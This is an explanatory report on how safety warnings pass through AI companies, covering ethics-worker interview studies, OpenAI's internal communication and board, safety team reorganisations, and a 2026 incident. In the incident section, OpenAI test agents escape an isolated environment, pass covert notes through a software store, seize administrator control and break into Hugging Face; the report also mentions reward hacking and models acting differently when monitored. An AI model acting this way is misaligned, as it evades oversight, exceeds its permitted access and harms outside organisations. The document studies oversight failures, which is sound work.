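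This made a personal campaign part of a formal channel, so the questions could stay in use after the person who wrote them left. It also brought new contacts, since people in other teams saw the questions and offered to help. But the data scientist doubted that the arrangement would last without more support from senior managers, and thought that fairness needed its own procedure. A privacy form is also likely to work poorly for some fairness problems.

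People with official ethics jobs often had to rely on personal contacts. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. It calls them "ethics entrepreneurs" because they had a task but little authority, and had to win people over one at a time. They depended on relationships across the company and on sympathetic middle managers. One of them, called Dave in the paper, found out which members of a product team had the most influence. He then asked the team's manager and an engineer which people needed to be in the room when he presented his results.

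Another, called Kate, rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams. She told them she was there to help them make a better product, which in her experience everybody could support. Some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees instead asked what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out.

Both approaches put the concern in terms the listener already cares about, and both can leave out part of it. A system that treats a group of non-customers unfairly may still be a good product by the company's measures, and journalists may never hear of it. Several practitioners in the 2023 interviews by Deng and colleagues had similar doubts about giving engineers a fairness score. The score got the engineers' attention, but one product manager said the numbers lost many of the nuances. Engineers who saw the score rise could reasonably conclude that the problem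 was going away.

Ethics entrepreneurs also worked most closely with teams that welcomed them, and sometimes gave up on teams that didn't. As a result, the network had the fewest ties to the people least inclined to look for problems. A director at a large technology company, who was not on the ethics staff, told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult the company's fairness team. He said ethical issues rarely came up because the company was "well-managed", but academics had repeatedly criticised his part of it in public for racial bias in its algorithms.

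### What it costs the people who do it

Product managers usually controlled the time and money that ethics work needed. Teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model and the launch was close. An ethics worker who found a serious problem at that point had to ask the team to miss its deadline, and usually could not order a delay. One recommendation from a workshop held by Rakova and colleagues was to let people at several levels veto a project. That would resemble the carrier sailor's right to halt flying, but the sailor's superiors had agreed in advance not to punish him for a mistake.

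Dave had started the AI ethics work at a previous company and left partly because of this pressure. He expected that if something went wrong near a launch, he would be the one to see it and would have to become a whistleblower without protection. He thought the people companies asked to deliver bad news were often too junior to make the decision. Others said the risk was greater for women and members of minorities, who were also often the most committed to the work.

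This work can also be hard to see. One interviewee told Rakova and colleagues that many people who volunteered with their team struggled to fit this work into their performance evaluations. A machine-learning engineer in the 2023 interviews, who worked at a small start-up, kept getting the same questions about fairness from her colleagues, so she wrote an introductory course in her spare time. The company later gave it to all new employees. This made the company less dependent on her for the basics, but she had to keep revising the material as research moved on, sometimes several times in a week. Her workshop group agreed that managers usually overlooked such effort.

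Frequent reorganisations damaged the contacts that ethics workers relied on. An intern whom Ali and colleagues call James had three bosses in three months. He could not find out what the company had already learned, so he risked repeating old projects. The people who knew may still have worked there, but reorganisations make it harder to know whom to ask. Boeing had a similar problem when it moved the Crater analysis to Houston.

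Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. This could bias the results either way. People with the worst stories may be the least free to tell them, while people with nothing to complain about may not bother to reply.

### Do these findings apply to frontier laboratories?

Most of these studies are about fairness and product ethics, often at large technology firms. Nine of the 17 companies in the 2023 interviews had at least 25,000 employees, and the smallest in Ali and colleagues' study had about 6,000. Frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models, also have people who look for catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon. The interview studies contain little about a laboratory's *safety function*, which is the people and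 procedures that test and monitor models for these risks and advise on or decide whether to proceed.

Deng and colleagues call for research at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, because the companies' speed and the high stakes may create different problems. Most of the 161 studies they reviewed did not focus on generative AI. They consider it unclear whether the findings about expertise, accountability and organisation apply to companies that build generative models, and they name access to employees as a major obstacle to research.

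Safety testers are probably in a somewhat different position from ethics workers. When ethics workers recommended a fairness test, engineers asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no clear answer. A company worried about biological weapons can decide beforehand which test result would stop a release, so the tester has less need to persuade a product manager. But this helps only with anticipated dangers. A tester who notices something odd that no threshold covers is in much the same position as Dave.

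Other findings may carry over more easily. Pressure to launch is probably at least as strong at a frontier laboratory, and contractors are probably just as easy to leave out. In the studies Deng and colleagues reviewed, workers who label training data for AI companies had few ways to report problems with their instructions. Many worked through outside vendors and had no direct contact with the AI team, so what they noticed rarely affected decisions.

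Safety information also has to pass between companies. The developer of a general-purpose model may never see how it behaves in a hospital's software, while the software company may know little about how the developer trained it. An engineer can walk over to another department in her own company but may not know anyone at the customer's firm, and this lack of a contact is a bigger obstacle than a contact's fear of speaking up.

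### An engineer's year at OpenAI

First-hand descriptions of daily communication in a frontier AI laboratory are rare. One of the most detailed is *Reflections on OpenAI*, which the engineer Calvin French-Owen published on calv.info in July 2025, three weeks after leaving the company. The programmer Simon Willison linked to it on his blog on 15 July and wrote that it was full of detail about OpenAI's culture that he had not seen elsewhere (Willison, 2025).

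French-Owen joined in May 2024, when OpenAI had a little over 1,000 employees. A year later it had more than 3,000, and he had been there longer than about 70 percent of them. Nearly all communication ran on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and he received perhaps ten emails while he was there. Leaders regularly joined discussions on Slack. Employees who didn't choose their channels and notifications carefully would find Slack very distracting.

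Like the carriers' voice circuits, a Slack channel lets people follow work that isn't theirs and speak up when something looks wrong. Unlike a phone call, it also leaves a record. But a circuit's dozen listeners shared a routine, whereas an employee who has muted a channel misses any warning posted there. When a message goes to a hundred people, each can assume that somebody else will answer. OpenAI also kept several Slack workspaces with different access permissions, and French-Owen couldn't tell people in detail what he was working on. These points about safety are inferences from his general description, which doesn't trace any particular warning.

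OpenAI worked from the bottom up. When he asked about the research plan for the next quarter, he was told there wasn't one, though the company later introduced one. Small groups started projects without asking permission, and three or four prototypes of Codex, the company's programming agent, existed before it decided to launch one. He also saw about half a dozen separate software libraries for jobs such as managing queues. Some of this duplication was deliberate experimentation, but some probably happened because teams didn't know what others had built. A team could miss another team's worrying test result for the same reason.

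French-Owen thought good research managers were extremely valuable and scarce. The best could "connect the dots between many different research efforts" and combine them in a larger model. This is the clearest description from inside a frontier laboratory of middle managers linking separate groups, but he was describing work to improve models, not safety work, and linking groups was part of the managers' official jobs. Teams also got help quickly through personal requests. When the Codex team needed experienced engineers to meet its launch date, it asked the managers of the ChatGPT engineers, and two people arrived the next day.

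Rapid growth makes such contacts harder to maintain. Suppose every employee can keep up with 100 colleagues. In a company of 1,000, each knows a tenth of the staff, and in a company of 3,000, about one in thirty. If contacts were spread at random, two employees who had never met would have about ten acquaintances in common in the smaller company (1,000 × 0.1 × 0.1) and about three in the larger one. Real contacts cluster within teams, so two people in distant teams would have fewer still. The company therefore depends more on whoever knows both teams, while most of the staff are too new to know who that is.

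French-Owen saw more safety work at OpenAI than he thought its critics would expect. Many people were building safety systems, mostly against practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and help with biological weapons. Fewer worked on theoretical risks, such as a model that seeks power. But he worked on products, including Codex, so he probably saw little of how safety staff argued among themselves or with senior managers. He also liked the company and said he might return.

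In August 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that many staff had connected ChatGPT to Slack, and that people disliked getting a request for help from a colleague's ChatGPT even if they would gladly have done the same work for the colleague (quoted in Willison, 2026). This suggests that employees still value a personal request. That may matter more for an awkward warning than for an ordinary task, because the recipient of a warning wants to know who is worried and how much. However, this is one executive's impression, and he was not talking about safety.

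### What OpenAI's directors heard in a hallway

Reporting on OpenAI's board includes a rare example of someone passing on safety information by word of mouth at a frontier laboratory. Most of it comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about the company. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt, the chief executive told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, a director, later learned that the committee had approved only one. TBPN Digest (2025), in its own summary of Hagey's reporting, adds that Toner had asked for the documentation.

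Around the same time, Microsoft tested the unreleased GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval. According to TBPN Digest, Altman and Brockman did not mention this during a six-hour board meeting, and an independent director heard about it only in a hallway conversation afterwards. In the summer of 2023, a director overheard someone at a dinner party mention OpenAI's startup fund, and the board later discovered that Altman owned it personally.

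OpenAI had a formal committee for decisions of this kind and a board with the power to ask about them. On this account, the information was lost between the two because it had to pass through the chief executive. The directors learned of the missing approvals in two ways. Toner asked for documents and could compare them with what Altman had told the board. The India test came up in conversation, after the meeting at which the directors could have discussed it. Requesting documents requires knowing what to ask for, and learning through conversation depends on the right people happening to meet. Outsiders cannot tell how many other lapses both methods missed.

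Windows Central and others have repeated the India story, but they drew on the same reporting, so their agreement adds little evidence. Hagey relied on insiders' accounts of a bitter dispute that ended with the board dismissing Altman in November 2023 and his return within days. Toner herself has said that the board got no advance notice of ChatGPT and learned of its release on Twitter, according to Slashdot. OpenAI's later chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that an independent review had found that the board did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or security. His reply addresses why the board acted and doesn't contradict her account of how the directors got information.

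The people in this story are mostly directors and executives, not middle managers. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) summarises an investigation of which the same is true. The investigation describes memos in which staff collected alleged deceptions by Altman. These staff included Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, two senior figures who later left to found companies. Some directors saw the memos. But journalists pay most attention to famous people. These summaries don't name the person who told the director about India, who may well have been an ordinary employee.

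Fortune (2024) reported that departing OpenAI staff had been under an agreement not to criticise the company and could lose valuable shares if they broke it. The public record may therefore omit some of the people who carried warnings.

### The official routes

In May 2024 OpenAI's board set up a Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2024) reported that its first task was to spend 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes and then make recommendations to the full board. Its first members included Altman, Taylor, and the directors Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, so an employee with a concern about one of Altman's decisions would have had to bring it to a committee he sat on. Altman left the committee that September.

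Below the board, OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group made up of the company's safety leaders. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the group reviews evidence on whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards are good enough. It then advises the chief executive, or someone he has chosen, who makes the decision. The board's committee can ask for information, and the board can reverse the decision.

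Anthropic gave much of the work of handling safety information to one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the officer and the chief executive jointly approve decisions to train or release models, and the officer checks that the company follows the policy. Employees can anonymously report suspected breaches to the officer. The policy promises protection against retaliation and includes a way to take complaints about the officer to the board. At Google DeepMind, the Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against the company's AI principles, and the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, concentrates on extreme risks from very capable future systems.

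These arrangements establish whose job it is, a question people kept asking Rakova's volunteers. They also give staff somewhere to send a test result without relying on a friendly middle manager. The companies' documents can't show how the information gets into the report in the first place. An advisory group that discusses a summary depends on whoever wrote it, just as Ham's team depended on the manager who presented the Columbia analysis without its charts. If the summary omits a tester's doubts, the group can learn of them only by asking her or hearing from someone who knows her.

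Anthropic's anonymous reports are for breaches of the policy, so an employee who has only seen something strange must first decide whether it is a breach, and would probably ask a colleague. Reporting a breach also means accusing someone, which Rickover's compulsory weekly letters did not require. Anonymity makes the accusation safer to send, but the officer may then find it harder to ask the employee what she saw.

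## Why did early warnings at OpenAI not prevent the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that works on a task by itself, sometimes for a long time. OpenAI's staff had noticed signs of trouble three times in the seven weeks before the breach.

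Most of what the public knows about the early warnings comes from a 37-page technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. The report deals mainly with software, and OpenAI didn't name any of the employees who noticed the early signs or decided what to do about them.

### Three signs before the breach

The agents were supposed to work separately, but they had begun leaving notes for each other in an internal store of software packages. OpenAI calls this an improvised message board.

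| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to | OpenAI has not said |
| 27 June | A security monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a test and found the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
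| 5 July | After the software store crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it | They opened a security incident, took the store offline and rebuilt it |

OpenAI hasn't said whether the team that noticed the problem in May worked on research, alignment or security, or whether it told anyone else.

OpenAI began a full investigation only after an outage in early July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), the outage led staff to discover that the agents had compromised the store. Staff fixed the weakness they had found and reported it to the software's maker. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

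At that point, OpenAI wrote, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, confirmed this in an August post on X quoted by WIRED: "we weren't aware of the agent covert comms at that point." Responders had found the board eight days before the July incident, and the other team had seen an agent using it almost six weeks before.

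Both alerts came at weekends, according to the dates OpenAI gives, and the one on 5 July came during the Independence Day holiday. Someone on call at a weekend probably has fewer colleagues to ask, though OpenAI hasn't said whether this made any difference.

### How two investigations became one

The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July but didn't know who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intrusion had affected its own data. Neither company had then connected the intrusion to OpenAI's tests.

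On Sunday 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised another alert. This time responders began stopping the tests within six hours. The next day, they found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace the credentials.

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the address of OpenAI's software store and the same account at the outside service, so both companies were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. WTOP News' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had learned only that week who was responsible.

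The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*, citing Reuters, dates the first communication between the companies to around 20 July. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, which conflicts with that date unless Reuters didn't count a customer's enquiry. Hugging Face had already called in the FBI by 20 July.

The two investigations seem to have been connected through a routine security courtesy, by which anyone who finds another company's stolen credentials is expected to tell that company, whether or not they know someone there. OpenAI doesn't say whether the person who made contact knew anyone at Hugging Face. The OpenAI team that saw the message board in May may not have had a similar habit of telling the company's security staff.

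### Which explanations do the documents support?

Metz and Stone reported in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI said it had known since late May that its models were reaching the internet. Only one team at OpenAI had known this.

OpenAI's own documents most clearly support two explanations for why the early warnings did not lead to action. First, on-call staff looked at the problem in June and did not think it serious enough to stop the test. Second, what employees had learned in May and June either did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident or did not reach them in a form they understood. The evidence that the problem fitted no reporting category is weaker. The evidence of pressure to release models comes from other sources and concerns a different warning.

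**Staff saw a warning and judged it minor.** This certainly happened on 27 June, although OpenAI hasn't explained the on-call staff's reasoning. They traced an alert about activity that looked like hacking to a test of how well models can hack, and may have thought the test explained the alert. They may also have been used to agents breaking rules. OpenAI describes reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score in a way its developers didn't intend, as a common problem that it is constantly fixing. An employee who has seen many harmless cases may assume the next one is harmless too.

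Their advice may have been reasonable given what they knew, and they may not have heard that another team had already seen agents reach the internet. Saying that a test needn't stop also doesn't mean that nobody needs to look into it further. For May, there is no record of anyone making a judgement.

**Nobody linked the teams.** OpenAI wrote that recognising this kind of behaviour can require specialists in alignment, safety, security and post-training (the later stage of a model's training). The most obvious reading is that researchers and security staff knew different things.

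Poor communication between departments can't be the whole explanation. The responders in June were acting on an alert from a security tool, so they were presumably security staff or worked closely with them. Yet a week later, the leaders in charge of security incidents didn't know what the responders had found. The information may also have been lost on its way up, or between one on-call shift and the next.

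"Not apparent" could also mean that nobody told the leaders about the message board, that the responders mentioned it in a written record the leaders didn't read, or that the leaders read about it and didn't see why it mattered. A rule requiring staff to report such things would help mainly in the first case. WIRED asked why employees who knew about the board had apparently not alerted Stuckey and other executives. OpenAI's spokesperson answered only that, in hindsight, the company could have responded earlier.

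**No reporting category fitted.** OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before the breach, but is only now adding a procedure for misalignment, which is when a model pursues something its developers didn't intend. OpenAI says agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the traditional categories of safety or security incident.

The response on 5 July supports this to some extent. Staff treated the problem as a break-in, so they removed the intruders' access, repaired the flaw and told the supplier. That was a sensible way to deal with a human intruder, but the agents were OpenAI's own models, and the company was about to run more of them. An alignment researcher might have asked why the models were doing this and whether they would do it again. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents set up a new message board the next day.

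However, the team in May saw an odd message, but it also saw agents reaching the internet from a place where they weren't supposed to have access, which is easy to classify as a security problem. The idea that the behaviour was too new to classify may explain why people paid little attention to the message board, but it doesn't explain the silence about internet access. That idea is also convenient for a company that has to explain why it didn't act.

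*OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of a New York Times article from 29 September. The newspaper reported that two employees had emailed top executives months before the breach because they feared OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to the article, the executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said OpenAI added no further security measures.

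The reporters had seen the messages, so this is stronger evidence than memory alone. It also concerns a weakness that OpenAI later acknowledged. The company uses software to check its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it wasn't running this software on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam quoted by WTOP News, objected in July to talk of an AI going rogue, because people had decided to switch off safeguards for the test.

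The emails, as the newspaper describes them, were about monitoring in general. They don't explain why nobody passed on news of the message board, and the passage doesn't show whether the employees had asked for monitoring of these particular tests. The newspaper wrote that executives "ignored" the warning, although by its own account they rejected it in a reply. Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, called for the management to be replaced.

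The two employees didn't need an informal coordinator to pass on their warning, because it reached people with the power to act on it. Better contacts between teams would not have helped unless they had also changed the executives' minds. OpenAI's technical report doesn't discuss whether release dates affected the June advice or the decision to restart tests on 7 July. The restart was quick, but a team that believed it had fixed the problem might have restarted just as quickly without a deadline.

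### Did anyone try an informal route?

The published documents don't show whether anyone raised the problem informally with colleagues on other teams. Someone on the team that noticed it in May may have mentioned it to a friend in security who thought nothing of it. An on-call engineer in June may have asked an alignment researcher for advice and received no answer before the weekend was over. Or perhaps nobody thought to ask. We therefore can't conclude from this case that informal networks failed, or that a well-connected employee would have prevented the breach.

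The missing evidence may be in OpenAI's Slack messages. Nearly all of the company's internal communication ran on Slack when Calvin French-Owen worked there, so a question to a colleague would probably have left a record. WIRED reported that attorneys general from 15 states had asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

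The only independent study published so far can't supply the missing information. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI invited two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the incident, but asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. That period begins on the day the tests restarted and leaves out all three earlier signs. METR and Redwood also concentrated on how the agents worked together rather than on how OpenAI's staff did.

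The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw OpenAI's own review with help from outside advisers, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July. But the company was also using outside lawyers and facing official inquiries, so it had reason to choose its words carefully. In the technical report, it wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it went further and admitted a failure, writing that they "should have" and that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings had contributed to the incident.

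Alignment and security specialists did combine their knowledge after the breach. According to *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI first described the events in detail at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, where the speakers were Eric Wallace, an alignment and safety researcher, and Michael Dalton, a security engineer. They traced the events back to early May. If two people from these specialities had talked in late May, they would have had much less information, but the conversation might have prompted someone to check what other agents were doing.

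### Would an earlier warning have stopped the breach?

If OpenAI's leaders had heard about the message board, they might have prevented the breach, but this is less certain than it looks in hindsight. They knew on 5 July that agents had taken control of an internal system, and they still let the tests resume two days later, once staff had made repairs.

Control of one system looks like a flaw in that system, which staff could repair. Several weeks of messages between agents in different tests would instead have suggested that the models had picked up a habit, which rebuilding the store would not remove. If the leaders had understood this, they would have had a good reason to postpone the restart until someone had studied the models. The breach began four days after the restart, so even a week's delay would have changed events, although the agents might still have broken out later.

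Stopping the test on 27 June would probably have achieved less by itself, because it would have ended one run without fixing the flaws or changing the models. It would have been more useful for drawing attention, because someone would have had to explain to the people running the test why it had stopped and decide when it could restart.

### The revised escalation process

In its August report, OpenAI promised four changes to how it handles signs of misalignment. The last column shows which explanations each change would address.

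| Promised change | What it is meant to settle | Explanation it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Severity triggers | Which behaviour staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents | No category fitted; staff judged it minor |
| Escalation protocol | What happens after a monitoring system or an employee spots such behaviour | Nobody linked the teams |
| Named ownership | Which safety, security and other teams must take part in the response | Nobody linked the teams |
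| Decision rights | Who can pause or stop a test, tell affected outsiders and approve a restart | Staff judged it minor; in part, pressure to release |

Under these rules, the team that saw the message board in May would have had to report it even if its members thought it harmless. An alignment specialist would probably have heard about the June alert. The July restart would have needed approval from someone with clear authority to give it.

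OpenAI's monitoring software now also sends the most severe alerts to people on call at any hour. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. By contrast, the engineers who wanted photographs of the shuttle Columbia had to prove that there was a problem.

This rule will disrupt a lot of work if there are many false alarms. Suppose the software raises 50 severe alerts a month and 49 are false. If staff can rule out 80 percent of the false ones in half an hour, the rest will still cause about ten unnecessary pauses a month (49 × 0.2 ≈ 10). Researchers who lose a day's work each time will want the people on call to be less cautious, and pressure to release models could return in this form. OpenAI is also working on systems that stop a test automatically if nobody responds, which would remove some of that pressure from individuals.

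The promised changes do little about executives who hear a warning and decide to go ahead. Decision rights can make clear who approved a restart and has to answer for it. But if that person is also responsible for the release date, the two employees who wrote the emails would probably get the same reply. OpenAI has shown that it will accept delays after an accident, by pausing some training and keeping its largest planned training run on hold, but a delay is harder to accept when nothing has happened yet.

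A list of triggers, like a test threshold set in advance, covers only what somebody has anticipated. OpenAI can now include messages between agents as a trigger because it knows what they led to, but it acknowledges that future incidents may not resemble this one. Knowing which teams are responsible helps employees with anything not on the list, but only while those teams exist. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, the company has already broken up one of the most relevant teams.

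In August, OpenAI was still developing the triggers and had not finished specifying which teams had to respond. It was also continuing a separate review of how it had handled the early signs.

### The dismissal of three safety employees

The new protocol depends partly on employees reporting what they see, and a dispute in October may affect how willing they are to do so. OpenAI had just dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

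The three alleged that OpenAI had used pretexts to punish them for speaking openly about safety or working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that he was told in his exit call that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing confidential company information. OpenAI denied the allegations and said the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI set out its position both publicly and in an internal memo.

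Outsiders can't tell from these statements who is right. OpenAI has not published details of what the employees allegedly disclosed, and a company has legitimate reasons to control information about security flaws. But the people best placed to link OpenAI with outside researchers are also the most likely to be accused of saying too much. If the rules are unclear, cautious employees will discuss less than they are allowed to.

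In a letter to OpenAI's safety leaders, the three warned that their dismissal was having a chilling effect on former colleagues. They have an interest in saying so, and nobody has measured the effect. OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations, which included supporting open discussion between its safety researchers and those outside the company. Employees deciding whether to report something strange will probably be influenced more by what they believe happened to the three than by OpenAI's statement.

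## What happens when AI safety teams are reorganised or their members leave?

Between May 2024 and February 2026, OpenAI dissolved three teams that worked on long-term safety or on the company's mission. In August 2026 it denied a report that it had dissolved a fourth. Some of the work continued elsewhere in the company each time, and some of the staff stayed. But a company can still lose information in a reorganisation if people no longer know whom to tell about a problem, or if the person they used to tell has left.

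### Four changes at OpenAI

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 to find ways of controlling AI systems far more intelligent than people. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024 and that OpenAI folded the team into its wider research. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Goldman reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) that some who stayed moved to teams where they could work on similar projects. An OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company was proud of its safety record and considered rigorous debate about the risks crucial.

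OpenAI's AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people.) In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, Brundage described his job as advising executives and the board on how ready the company and the world were for AGI. He thought neither was ready, but he expected OpenAI to keep investing more in safety and said he was leaving mainly for independence and the freedom to publish. OpenAI moved the team's economists under its new chief economist and the other members to various teams. Brundage arranged for some projects to go to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam.

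In February 2026, Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had also closed its Mission Alignment team and moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. According to Data Phoenix, OpenAI described the team as "a support function" that helped staff and the public understand the company's mission. It called the change a routine reorganisation and said the employees would do similar work in other roles, but did not name them. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment. This is misleading if OpenAI's description is right, because Superalignment did technical research on controlling AI.

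The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. The newspaper said senior staff in existing teams had taken over separate areas such as biology and cybersecurity. On 18 August, OpenAI denied disbanding the team. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Engadget apologised for its original story and now understands that the only change is that Dylan Scandinaro no longer heads the team.

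The two accounts are closer than they sound. As The Next Web points out, nobody disputes that different people are responsible for different kinds of risk, and the Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. The accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. OpenAI did not say in its statement whether the biology and cybersecurity staff still meet and write a joint assessment, which would be useful to know.

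The arrangement isn't entirely new either, and the team had lost its leader at least twice before Scandinaro moved. OpenAI moved its first head, Aleksander Mądry, to other research in July 2024. His successor stepped down in early 2025, and a spokesperson then said that several teams shared the preparedness work. OpenAI hired Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to run Preparedness, and about five months later he moved to work on self-improving AI.

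OpenAI had carried out a larger reorganisation a few weeks before the disputed one. In July 2026, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new title was vice president of research and safety. The head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, left, and Jain replaced him, at first temporarily. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) reports that Chen's memo mentioned growing difficulties in coordinating safety work, so OpenAI was trying to solve the kind of problem that critics feared the change would make worse.

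### Changes at other developers

OpenAI gets more press coverage than its competitors, and its former staff talk more, so a longer list of safety team closures doesn't prove that it treats safety staff worse. Other companies have made similar changes.

In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group building generative AI products, saying they would continue to support responsible development across the company. Google split up its Responsible Innovation team, which reviewed projects against the company's AI principles, around the beginning of 2024. Soon afterwards, Google DeepMind brought much of its safety research together in a new AI Safety and Alignment organisation. The teams that Meta and Google broke up mostly dealt with ethics and product harms, so their work was closer to that of the people in the responsible-AI interviews than to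 that of OpenAI's Preparedness team.

In October 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan succeeded another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, as the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. The role kept its duties, so employees still had somewhere to send a report. Anthropic has also lost safety leaders, including Mrinank Sharma, who led its safeguards research and resigned in February 2026.

xAI's safety staff was small to begin with. CNN reported in January 2026 that three people who had worked on safety there announced their departures shortly before a scandal over sexualised images that users made with Grok, the company's chatbot. The timing doesn't show that the departures contributed to the scandal, but in a team that small, three people may be most of those who know how a safeguard works.

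These cases suggest that moving safety staff into product or research groups is common in the industry. The results are hard to judge because none of the companies has published how its staff passed on warnings before and after the moves.

### Should safety staff sit together or with the developers?

Chen argued that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made a similar case for "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. A separate team that first sees a model just before launch can find a flaw, but by then the developers have made many of the choices that caused it. Ethics workers at technology companies described the same problem in interviews.

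People can also file warnings with a central team and then forget about them. A tester who sits beside the engineers hears about changes that seemed too minor to write up, and can ask about them the same day.

Moving people may also create useful contacts between teams, though this depends on friendships that a company can't order people to keep up. If the seven members of Mission Alignment had each gone to a different team and all stayed in touch, they would have directly linked 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs of teams. If only three had stayed in touch, they would have linked just three pairs.

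Critics of integration worry mostly about independence. They argued in The Next Web in July that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a launch than one that reports separately. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* also warns of losing a counterweight to people whose job is to make models more capable. An embedded tester may also depend on the head of the product for her next promotion, which gives her a reason to soften bad news.

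Dividing the work by subject can also keep people from connecting related observations. Suppose a biology tester notices that a model does worse on a test when its instructions mention safety, and a cybersecurity tester notices that an agent deleted part of a log. Each might dismiss the observation as a glitch. Together, the observations could suggest that the model behaves differently when it detects monitoring, which is a problem for everyone's tests. Testers on the same team might compare notes over lunch, but when they work on separate teams, someone has to hear about both observations to connect them.

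On OpenAI's account, that person could be Jain, because all three research leaders report to her. But she will mostly see what they choose to report, and each of them would have a good reason to leave out a glitch. Somebody lower down who talks to testers in all three areas would have a better chance of noticing the connection.

A safety team can be both integrated with developers and independent of them. A company could place testers with the developers, let someone outside the project decide the testers' pay and promotion, and have the testers meet every week to compare odd results. NASA combined integration and independence in its technical authority from 2006. This did not prevent the later trouble with Starliner, but it shows that an organisation can decide where people work separately from who can overrule them.

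### What evidence would decide it?

A useful study would track warnings rather than organisation charts. It would compare the same company before and after a reorganisation, or teams that reorganised at different times.

| What to measure | Result that favours spreading staff | Result that favours one team |
|---|---|---|
| Time from a first observation to someone who can stop a test | Shorter | Longer |
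| Related observations from different teams that somebody connects | More | Fewer |
| Stage at which safety staff first examine a model | Earlier | No earlier |
| Serious problems that lead to a delay or a change | A larger share | A smaller share |
| Contact between safety staff a year after the move | Continues | Fades |

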